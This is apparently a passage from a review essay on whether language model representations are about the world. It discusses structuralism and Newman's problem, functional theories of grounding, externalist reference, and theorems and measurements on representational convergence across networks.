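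Newman's problem arises in practice when researchers compare neural networks. They have to decide which differences between two networks are only differences of description, as when one map is a rotated copy of another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a loose enough standard makes agreement nearly automatic. Suppose two networks each encode the same three inputs as vectors of three numbers. If neither network's three vectors lie in a plane through the origin, some linear transformation carries the first network's vectors exactly onto the second's, regardless of what either network has learned. The general result covers any number of inputs up to the length of the vectors. Most actual comparisons use a stricter standard that counts only angle-preserving changes as differences of description, so two networks can fail to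 agree.

### What a structuralist can add

S seems contrived, and the obvious reply is to rule out relations like it. David Lewis argued in 1984 that some relations are more natural than others because they reflect real similarities and differences between things. "Is north of" is fairly natural, unlike a list of pairs containing a teapot and the moon. Lewis also argued that a word refers to the most natural thing that fits how people use it.

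We still need a way to tell which relations are natural, and the form of their definitions doesn't provide one. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate this with Nelson Goodman's word "grue". In their version, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has seen is therefore grue. "Bleen" means the same with the colours swapped. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition contains a date and an "or", but "green" would seem contrived for the same reason to a speaker who began with "grue" and "bleen". That speaker would define "green" as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. Newman had already noticed that structure can't separate real relations from made-up ones, so anyone who relies on that distinction has given up the claim that structure is enough.

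Naturalness also works better for large structures than for small ones. Edinburgh, London and Paris happen to be in alphabetical order from north to south, so the three vectors fit the spelling of the names as well as they fit the cities' latitudes. With ten thousand place names, spelling and latitude would no longer match, but some ambiguities would remain. For example, a mirror image of the globe preserves all the distances between cities, so distances alone don't determine which direction in the model is east and which is west.

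A structuralist can also require that a representation have the right causes. The vectors are about cities and not about a teapot because the positions of cities affected what people wrote, and the writing shaped the vectors. Putnam anticipated this and answered that anyone can reinterpret the word "causes" along with all the others. Lewis replied that the theory requires a causal connection to exist, whether or not anyone says it does. Lewis seems to have the stronger argument, because a word's causal history doesn't change when a philosopher reinterprets the word "cause".

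Adding a causal condition brings back the question of which link in the causal chain the state is about, but structure now helps to answer it. The spellings of city names aren't arranged like the globe, so a close and extensive match between the vectors and the globe is evidence that the vectors aren't only about spelling. The match is much weaker evidence that the vectors are about the cities rather than people's beliefs about them, because those beliefs have nearly the same structure as the actual geography, differing only where people are wrong.

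Shea also requires that the system use the match, as people use a map of Toronto to find their way. A pattern of cracks in a wall might match the city's streets just as well, but nobody's success in getting around depends on it.

### When training could ground a language model

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, applies the functional theory to language models in detail. They first circulated it in April 2023 and published a much revised version in February 2026. They begin by separating five things that people mean by "grounding":

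- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two people do in conversation to make sure they have understood each other.
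- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as the medical rules that MYCIN, an early expert system, consulted to diagnose blood infections.

They argue that only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds connect it to another representation, and what that one is about still has to be explained. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. Their conclusion counts against Harnad's proposal that sensory representations would solve the problem. The 2023 version made this point with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model that learned to predict these recordings would have ample sensorimotor grounding. But like a language model, it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world,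 though much richer ones.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Language models meet the first condition fairly easily, because what people write depends partly on what the world is like. This connection to the world is indirect, but people can also think about things they know only indirectly. Most have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it because others have told them about it.

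The selection condition is harder, because the immediate task in training is to predict tokens, and only the next token can make a prediction right or wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give states a further function that depends on the world. Their main example is preference tuning, a later stage of training in which judges compare pairs of answers. In a simplified case, it works like this:

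1. Judges see two answers and choose the more factually accurate one.
2. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other.
3. Internal states that carry information about the facts help to produce accurate answers, so training strengthens them for that reason.
4. Those states now have the function of carrying that information, and they fail at it when they lead the model to a false answer.

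A model that often gets things wrong can meet these conditions, since failure is possible only for something that has a function.

The weak point is the judges, who can choose only the answer that seems accurate to them. When they are right, training equally rewards a state that tracks the facts and one that tracks what judges will believe. The same ambiguity arises for the frog, whose state could be about food or about small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid it in their example by stipulating that the judges rank answers by truth. They also regard worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided, because they think theories of content should be judged by how well they explain behaviour. But "true" and "convincing" predict different behaviour on any question that judges get wrong, so the choice between them matters for explanation too. Training that checks whether a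 program runs leaves less room for the ambiguity, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The philosopher Grindrod objects that preference tuning is too minor a procedure to give a model's states content, since it is not what makes today's models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any.

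They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself. People can describe one state of affairs in many ways, so a model that tracks that state needs to store less than one that memorises the descriptions. The argument is most convincing for board games, where strict rules link the text of a game to the position on the board, and where intervention experiments suggest that a model's record of the position affects its predictions. Ordinary text has few such rules, and they expect the argument to hold for it only in limited domains.

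Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory faces a version of the Swampman case. Suppose someone gives an untrained model random parameters that happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers to every question, but they hold that only the trained model has states about the world, because nothing in the untrained one's past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. A little further training would start to give the untrained model's states content, as experience does for Swampman.

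They also conclude that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, so they doubt that its states have any function beyond matching. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they take a more favourable view of recent robot models trained on images, language and movement, because some of their internal states persist by helping to choose actions that work.

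### Words that arrive already meaning something

The words in a model's output might refer to things even if none of its internal states do. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke argued that "Nixon" refers to Nixon because a chain of speakers links each use of the name to the occasion when someone gave it to him. A speaker can join the chain while knowing almost nothing about the person named. In one of Kripke's examples, people know of the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms that Dedekind actually discovered. They are wrong about Peano, so they must be referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings in a model's training data have histories of this kind, and that this may be enough to connect the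 model's words to the world.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't in general ground its reference. "Water" refers to H₂O, rather than another liquid that looks and tastes the same, because people encountered H₂O when they used the word. Ostertag appeals to work on contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. For example, the setting of the points explains why a train went to Leeds rather than York, but not why it was moving. Similarly, history might explain why "water" refers to one liquid rather than another without explaining why it refers at all. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposite tradition, internalism, which looks for meaning in the speaker's mind.

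The main point of disagreement is probably Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement that a borrower intend to use a name as others do. If they are right, a model's words refer only if the model has intentions. Without that requirement, reference is very easy to achieve, and the words suggested by an old phone's autocomplete may refer too. Inherited reference would still matter, because it would make a false sentence about Lyon a mistake about Lyon rather than just an odd string. But it would leave open whether anything inside the model resembles Lyon or keeps track of it.

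### What agreement between models leaves open

Networks trained on different data often represent the same inputs as similar, and Huh and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are converging on a model of one reality. Landau and Keren argue that this agreement can't show what the networks represent. For example, two image networks might both respond to a horse at dusk as they do to a dog. Their responses would match, but the match would not show whether the state they share is about dogs, about dogs and badly lit horses, or about a certain kind of outline.

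Landau and Keren allow a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to the stronger claim that the networks are recovering the structure of reality itself. They find this claim in Huh and colleagues' comparison with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal what the world is like. Their argument doesn't count against the modest reading, because a statistical model can match the source of its data whether or not its states have content.

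Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a geometry, but separate this from four further claims: that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last claim and take no position on the other three. One of their examples is the word "dragon", which lies close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, just as its Portuguese equivalent lies close to "serpente" and "monstro". Pictures of dragons occupy a similar place among pictures. Dragons can't have produced this match, because they don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp also cite John Locke's experiment in which someone warms one hand, cools the other and puts both in the same bowl of water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so words like "hot" may partly describe the person.

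They trace the shared geometry to people, who make both texts and pictures from their own experience, so the same patterns appear in both. Even photographs reflect human perception, because an ordinary camera records only the wavelengths that human eyes can see, often from the height of a human head. Audio equipment likewise samples sound at rates chosen to suit human ears. An intelligent species from another planet might produce data with a very different geometry. Networks that agree may therefore have learned what human records of the world have in common.

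Showing that "hot" isn't fundamental does little to weaken Huh and colleagues' argument, because they use Plato loosely and describe only a model of how events occur together. The dragons are a more serious problem, because they show that networks can come to agree, through human culture, about things that don't exist outside it.

In Ramidi and Scharp's own theory, representations get their meaning from the process that produced them. Patterns in the world shape human experience, which in turn shapes words and images. Not every word has to be about something, as long as it belongs to a system that arose in this way. This causal account answers Newman and explains why the teapot is irrelevant. It doesn't yet explain what would make a particular state mistaken, which the functional theories were meant to do.

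### What each theory would count as evidence

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to things in the world, for example, whether "Lyon" refers to Lyon. The answer depends on where the model's words came from and on what it takes to borrow a name, and researchers can investigate both without looking inside the model. If they found that a model's vectors for ten thousand places were arranged as the places are on the globe, that would not help answer the question.

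A structuralist would want to know whether the match also holds for places the researchers didn't use to find it, since with enough freedom they could have fitted the vectors to almost anything. The most useful places to test would be those whose locations people often get wrong. San Diego lies east of Reno, for example, but many people think it lies to the west because California is mostly west of Nevada. Vectors that put San Diego west of Reno would match people's beliefs better than they match the globe.

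Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a virtual world where researchers control all the facts, generating images and text from it, and checking whether separately trained models recover those facts. They also propose comparing models with brain recordings from other primates, which would help show how much of the shared geometry is unique to humans.

On a functional theory, the arrangement matters only if the model uses it. Landau and Keren ask for evidence of which internal states carry the content, what later parts of the network do with them, and how they contribute to success and failure at a task. Researchers can get direct evidence of this by changing a state and watching the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that the content might not match any human concept, so a state that roughly follows latitude could be about something for which people have no word. They would also need to know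 what training rewarded. Their randomly filled model would pass every test that its trained twin passes. On their theory, then, examining the finished parameters could not settle whether a state is about the world without a record of how the model got them.

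## What prediction can recover in theory

Theories of content leave open how much of the world's structure a model could learn from its data. Researchers have proved several results about this by replacing the real world with a simpler one whose workings they can write down, then asking what an ideal learner or agent would have to know about it. How far such a result applies to a language model depends mostly on the result's assumptions about how the data come from the world.

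### The same similarities from pictures and from words

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a derivation for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, z₁, z₂ and so on, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a word. Both kinds of observation are deterministic, so the same event always produces the same picture and the same word, and one-to-one, so different events always produce different pictures and different words.

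A learner then sees only the pictures. Its training is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are pictures that occurred close together in time, and negative pairs are pictures drawn independently from the whole record. The learner gives each picture *a* a vector f(a) and judges a pair by the inner product of the two vectors, which it gets by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The derivation goes as follows:

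1. Training pushes the inner product towards the best possible judgement, which is the logarithm of the true odds that the pair is positive.
2. By Bayes' rule, those odds are P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)), multiplied by the ratio of positive to negative pairs in training. P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur near each other, and P(a) is the probability of *a* on its own.
3. The logarithm of the first factor is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*, which measures how much more often they co-occur than they would by chance. The second factor is the same for every pair. The inner product of f(a) and f(b) is therefore PMI(a, b) + c, where c is a constant.
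4. Because observation is one-to-one, the picture of rain occurs exactly when rain does, and so does the word "rain". Two pictures therefore have the same PMI as the two events behind them, and so do the two words.

A learner trained only on words thus ends up with the same similarities as one trained only on pictures, apart from the constant.

Suppose the world contains just four events, rain, umbrella, sun and sunglasses, each with a probability of 0.25. Each one occurs near itself with a probability of 0.125, near its natural partner with a probability of 0.0625, and near each of the other two with a probability of 0.03125. By chance, any two would co-occur with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Rain therefore occurs near rain twice as often as chance would have it, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The full set of PMI values, in bits, is:

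| | rain | umbrella | sun | sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| umbrella | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| sun | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| sunglasses | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If training uses twice as many positive pairs as negative ones, the constant is log₂ 2 = 1, so every inner product should be one more than the number in the table. These vectors meet that requirement:

- rain: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
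- umbrella: (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- sun: (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- sunglasses: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1)

The vector for rain has an inner product of 2 with itself, 1 with the vector for umbrella and 0 with the vector for sun. The picture learner and the word learner may learn different vectors, but the inner products must be the same.

Whether any vectors fit the table depends on the constant. With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the constant would be 0 and no vectors would fit, because the table's sixteen numbers add up to −4, but the sum of all the inner products is the squared length of the four vectors added together, which can't be negative. Huh and colleagues therefore add a condition that the world be "smooth" enough, which guarantees that some constant works. Roughly, each event must recur near itself often enough, compared with how unevenly different events co-occur.

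Matching similarities don't determine what each word refers to. If rain swaps places with sun, and umbrella with sunglasses, the table of similarities stays the same. Someone who had both sets of vectors but no captioned pictures couldn't tell whether "rain" belonged with the wet street or the blue sky. Real data are less symmetrical, and the unlabelled matching described earlier had some success. But in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) could not recover which item corresponded to which when they matched only the overall distributions of real embeddings. Adding pairs for as little as 1% of the data was enough to fix this.

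The events also don't have to be real. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be anything that indexes the observations, even if it has no physical meaning. This fits Ramidi and Scharp's point about dragons.

Huh and colleagues offer the derivation as one candidate for what networks converge on. Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, not by sorting pairs, but they cite work suggesting that predictive training also picks up co-occurrence relations.

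### When captions leave things out

Suppose now that the writer calls both sun and sunglasses "bright". The pictures haven't changed, but the text has only three words. "Bright" has a probability of 0.5, so by chance it would occur near itself with a probability of 0.25. It actually does so with a probability of 0.375, which gives it a PMI with itself of log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. The picture learner still has a PMI of 1 between sun and itself and 0 between sun and sunglasses. The word learner has a PMI of 0.58 for both pairs, because it has only one vector for the two things.

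More text wouldn't help, because sun and sunglasses relate to rain and umbrella in exactly the same way. The words around "bright" therefore don't show which one the writer meant, or even that there were two possibilities. The fourth step of the derivation fails because "bright" no longer occurs exactly when the sun does. The failure doesn't affect rain and umbrella, which keep their old values and both still have a PMI of −1 with "bright".

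Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds strictly only when observation loses no information. They ask how words could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they propose, without proving it, that two representations can agree only up to a cap set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. If a picture carries 2 bits, because it picks out one of four equally likely events, and a caption carries 1.5 bits, all shared with the picture, the cap would be 1.5 bits. They also report that language models' representations are more similar to image models' when the captions are more detailed.

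This kind of cap accounts for captions that contain too little information, but not for the selective reporting behind Bender and Koller's example of four-legged dogs. If people wrote "umbrella" only when someone carried one in fine weather, the word would appear near "sun", and a learner would associate umbrellas with sunshine.

### Keeping track of what is hidden

A sequence of observations can reveal something that no single observation does. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with hidden Markov models, which are machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. In one of their examples, the machine repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is.

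The best an observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state, and update it after every symbol x:

new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(x, j | i)

P(x, j | i) is the probability that the machine emits x and moves to state j when it is in state i. At the start, the observer gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The fixed 1 was twice as likely to produce it as the random bit, so the chance that the random bit comes next is now 2/3. If another 1 follows, it must have come from the random bit, because two 1s in a row can't happen any other way. The observer then knows a 0 is next.

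Belief states can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next symbol. Before seeing anything, the observer expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer again expects either with equal probability, but now knows that the symbol after that will be a 0. A predictor that treated these two states as the same would make worse predictions one symbol later, so training on the next symbol alone can reward a network for keeping information about the more distant future.

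An older theorem about optimal prediction guarantees that if a network carries a single internal state forward from symbol to symbol, that state must hold all of this information. Most language models are transformers, networks that instead look back over the whole preceding text, and Shai and colleagues could only hypothesize that these hold the information too. They tested the hypothesis by training small transformers on the output of such machines and fitting a linear probe from the hidden states to the correct beliefs.

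For one machine, the correct beliefs form an intricate fractal inside a triangle, and the probe recovered the same fractal from the transformer's hidden states. This is not the best evidence, because the machine's beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, according to a follow-up study. A second machine separates the two. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Distances between the transformer's states matched distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Any two of these bits are independent, so a learner that recorded only PMI would have found nothing. A transformer can therefore recover more than the pairwise statistics in Huh and colleagues' derivation.

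The machines in this study had only three to five hidden states, and they alone generated the data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) made the test more realistic by hiding a variable in ordinary-looking text. A language model wrote documents while the experimenter nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were ordered in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. A small transformer trained from scratch on these documents partly tracked the hidden variable (R² = 0.49). A probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the documents were generated. The transformer also arranged the variable's eight states in a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best, although the ring accounted for only 38% of the differences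 between the states' average vectors.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models, without further training, long strings of letters from 40 hidden machines, most of them newly designed. They recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the part of the models' hidden state that held the belief with an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, while writing in the correct belief left them about as good as before. Language models can therefore work out the hidden state of an unfamiliar process from its output alone and use it to predict.

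Even so, the data don't determine the process that produced them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many machines can produce the same stream of symbols, and they expect a network to track the states of the smallest one. For example, the world behind the captions that say "bright" has four events, but a machine with three states would produce exactly the same captions, so a model could predict them perfectly without distinguishing sun from sunglasses.

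### What watching cannot settle about causes

PMI is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two events causes the other. The table above fits a world where rain makes people open umbrellas as well as one where opening umbrellas brings on rain. Banning umbrellas would reduce rain only in the second world. Recording which event comes first helps only partly, because a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

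*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem: observation alone is almost never enough to work out everything that would happen if someone intervened. Additional assumptions can sometimes fill the gap.

Text is an unusual kind of observation, however, because people also write down what causes what and what happened when they tried something. A model can learn from such text that umbrellas don't bring rain. It then relies on writers who could test this themselves, and it inherits their mistakes.

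Richens and Everitt proved a result in the other direction. If an agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions after many kinds of changes to its environment, without retraining, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment, or an exact one if the decisions are perfect. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

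The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, though it may know which change has taken place. Its decisions must not affect the outcome by changing the environment, as in a task where someone makes a diagnosis but doesn't treat the patient. The result also may not hold in rare, finely tuned cases.

### Agents whose choices give away their model

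A later theorem covers agents whose actions do affect the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The paper shows that such a model can be extracted from a sufficiently capable agent just by giving it goals and watching what it does.

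Suppose a stiff door opens 30% of the times a robot pushes it. A researcher gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left and then aim for the door to open at most k times in its next 20 pushes, or turn right and aim for more than k. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. When k is 5, it should turn right, because the door has a 58% chance of opening more than five times. When k is 6, it should turn left, because the door has a 61% chance of opening at most six times. The researcher can infer from this switch that the door opens about 6 times in 20. The robot needed information about that probability to choose well, even though it never stated it.

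In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the researcher's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, so it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a probability of 0.3 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.065 for a perfect agent and about 0.092 for one that succeeds only half as often. An agent that is competent at long-term goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. The theorem doesn't cover agents that fail completely at some goals, but Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from these in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions.

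They also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Language models predict one token at a time, but they output probabilities that already describe how text tends to continue, whereas the agents in the theorem only choose actions, so the result does not clearly count against them. Whether language models also have a model of the world behind the text is still disputed.

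*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully see their surroundings. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals are still defined by the true states, so the agent has to know the true probabilities to choose well, even though it may not be able to tell when it has reached a goal. If the goals were defined only by observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

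The contest in Plato's cave, which rewards prisoners for guessing shadows, has a goal of the second kind, and so does token prediction. A robot that has to open a real door has a goal of the first kind. These theorems show what would have to be true of an agent that already succeeds in the world, but not that training on text produces one.

### Networks that match for another reason

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that networks can match for a reason other than having recovered the same world, which is the explanation Huh and colleagues' derivation might suggest. They explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, in which every layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers. Real networks do more between layers, but linear ones are simple enough to solve exactly.

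Two such networks learn to predict the same targets from the same examples, but each sees the inputs through its own reversible transformation, as if one had pictures and the other had captions that left nothing out. Many different parameter settings do this equally well. For instance, one layer could multiply a number by 100 and the next layer divide it by 100. The network's answers would stay the same, but between those two layers, inputs that differed in that number would lie much further apart. Almost all pairs of best solutions for the two networks therefore have hidden layers that don't match.

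Standard training finds solutions in which two networks' representations match. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters in small steps, using a few examples at a time. The size and randomness of these steps create a slight preference for solutions where individual examples would change the parameters less. Ziyin and Chuang prove that, among equally accurate solutions, this preference selects those in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale.

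Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because few solutions work for many tasks at once, larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. The proof here doesn't rely on any of these explanations. All the competing solutions compute the same function, and the training method alone determines which one the network learns. The targets don't have to be true either, since the proof works for any linear rule that connects inputs to targets, including an invented one.

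The theorem still requires a common source. If each network's data contain something the other's lack, or if the two have to predict differently transformed targets, the match generally breaks down. Agreement between such networks is therefore evidence that they learned from related data, but not that the data accurately reflected anything. The proof also covers only linear networks, and Ziyin and Chuang note that weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large parameters, is enough to spoil the perfect match. The claim in a plain-language summary of their work that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is now a theorem is therefore too strong.

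## Whether different models arrive at the same structure

Some simple networks provably match each other perfectly, but real ones don't, so researchers have to measure how alike they are. Most of this work tests Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when their training objectives and kinds of data differ. Under this hypothesis, today's networks may still differ a good deal, but larger and more capable ones should be more alike than smaller and weaker ones.

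Huh and colleagues attribute this to the three causes already mentioned: many tasks, capacity and simplicity. Many internal arrangements would let a network tell cats from dogs, but fewer would also let it judge distances and read road signs, and each further task rules out more. If one arrangement is best, two small networks may be unable to form it and end up with different substitutes, while two large ones can both get close to it. A large network could still fit its data in many convoluted ways, but Huh and colleagues think training favors simple solutions more strongly as networks get larger. The argument applies only to networks that must do well at many tasks. A system that only keeps a car in its lane might rely on shortcuts that no other system shares.

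### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare two networks by running the same items through both and checking whether the resulting vectors relate to one another in similar ways within each network. They can't compare the vectors number by number, because the fiftieth number in one network's vectors doesn't correspond to the fiftieth in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. To compare an image network with a language model, they use captioned pictures, giving the pictures to the image network and the captions to the language model.

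Neighbour overlap depends on which items lie closest together. Suppose one of 1,024 captioned pictures shows a lighthouse. A researcher finds the ten pictures closest to it in the image network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those pictures belong with three of those captions, the overlap for the lighthouse is 3/10. The score is the average overlap across all 1,024 items, and it is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among the ten in the other, so the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

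Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, however far apart. For each network, the researcher makes a table of the inner products between all the items' vectors, then shifts the numbers so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ² )

The result is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Suppose someone took a network with several tight clusters of items and moved just one cluster further away. Every item would keep its neighbours, so the neighbour overlap with the original network would still be 1, but CKA would fall.

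### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks that differed in design, training method and data. They grouped the networks by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could do, and measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The most capable networks represented the photographs in much the same way, while the weak ones varied more. This result is only weak evidence that the networks track the world. Quanta Magazine points out that if strong networks learned from the same data, they might just be better at picking up its quirks. Similarity between networks that learned from different kinds of data would be better evidence.

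For that comparison, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image networks. Those more similar to DINOv2, an image network trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. CLIP was more similar to the language models than other image networks were, as expected from its training on captions. Further training to sort pictures into categories reduced that similarity.

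They took a set of pictures with very detailed descriptions, used a language model to summarise the descriptions at several shorter lengths, and found that more detailed captions raised similarity.

The highest overlap between an image network and a language model was only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. That is about sixteen times what chance would give, so the resemblance is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

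### Scores that rise with size

A larger network can get a higher similarity score without being any more similar to another network. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis that networks become more alike as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces the inflated scores to the networks' width and depth.

Width is the number of entries in each vector. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so a table of their inner products has large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. Any two tables like this look alike. If two networks each gave n items random vectors of width d, their CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, they would score about 0.16 at a width of 200, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. Width also inflates the score when two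 networks do have something in common. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of items and neighbours.

Deeper networks can score as more similar simply by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. Even if all the similarity were due to chance, the best of 1,600 scores would tend to be higher than the best of 144.

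Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They deal the captions out at random, so that the lighthouse picture might end up with a caption about a beetle, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Any similarity that is left must come from luck and size. After many shuffles, they take the score that only 5% of them exceed, c, as the new zero point:

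calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

Scores below c count as zero. For example, an observed score of 0.6 with c at 0.4 becomes 0.33.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using the same Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure that depends on the overall layout, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to nearby items showed no similarity after calibration, so the networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

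Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis: as networks become more capable, they converge on which items are neighbours. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*. The Platonic hypothesis includes this claim, because networks with the same overall layout must also have the same neighbours. But networks can share neighbours without sharing a layout, so the Aristotelian hypothesis could be true even if the rest of the Platonic one is false. Gröger and colleagues say they found little evidence for the rest, but they did not disprove it. A correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but still positive.

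*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests an explanation for why networks would share neighbours without sharing distances. A network may represent a thing roughly as a sum of vectors for its attributes. A lighthouse, for example, might be the sum of "building", "coast", "tall" and "lamp". The lighthouse has the same attributes whatever the network, but the weight each attribute gets depends on the network's design and training. Things that share many attributes end up close together under almost any weights, while the exact distances depend on the weights.

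Bangachev and colleagues also expected networks to agree less about rare things, because a network represents things less precisely when it has seen few examples of them. They confirmed this for English words by comparing language models with other text models. The noise fell roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half as much. At least for text, some of the missing similarity seems to be noise that more data would reduce.

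They disagree with Gröger and colleagues about width. The comparison with random vectors suggests that longer vectors should be closer to right angles, but this was not so in the 30 models they examined. They think wider networks have more room to keep attributes apart, which makes the networks truly more alike. Width could have this effect and also raise similarity scores by chance. The shuffling test used by Gröger and colleagues works with the networks' own vectors, so its chance level doesn't depend on treating them as random.

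### What happens in a larger collection

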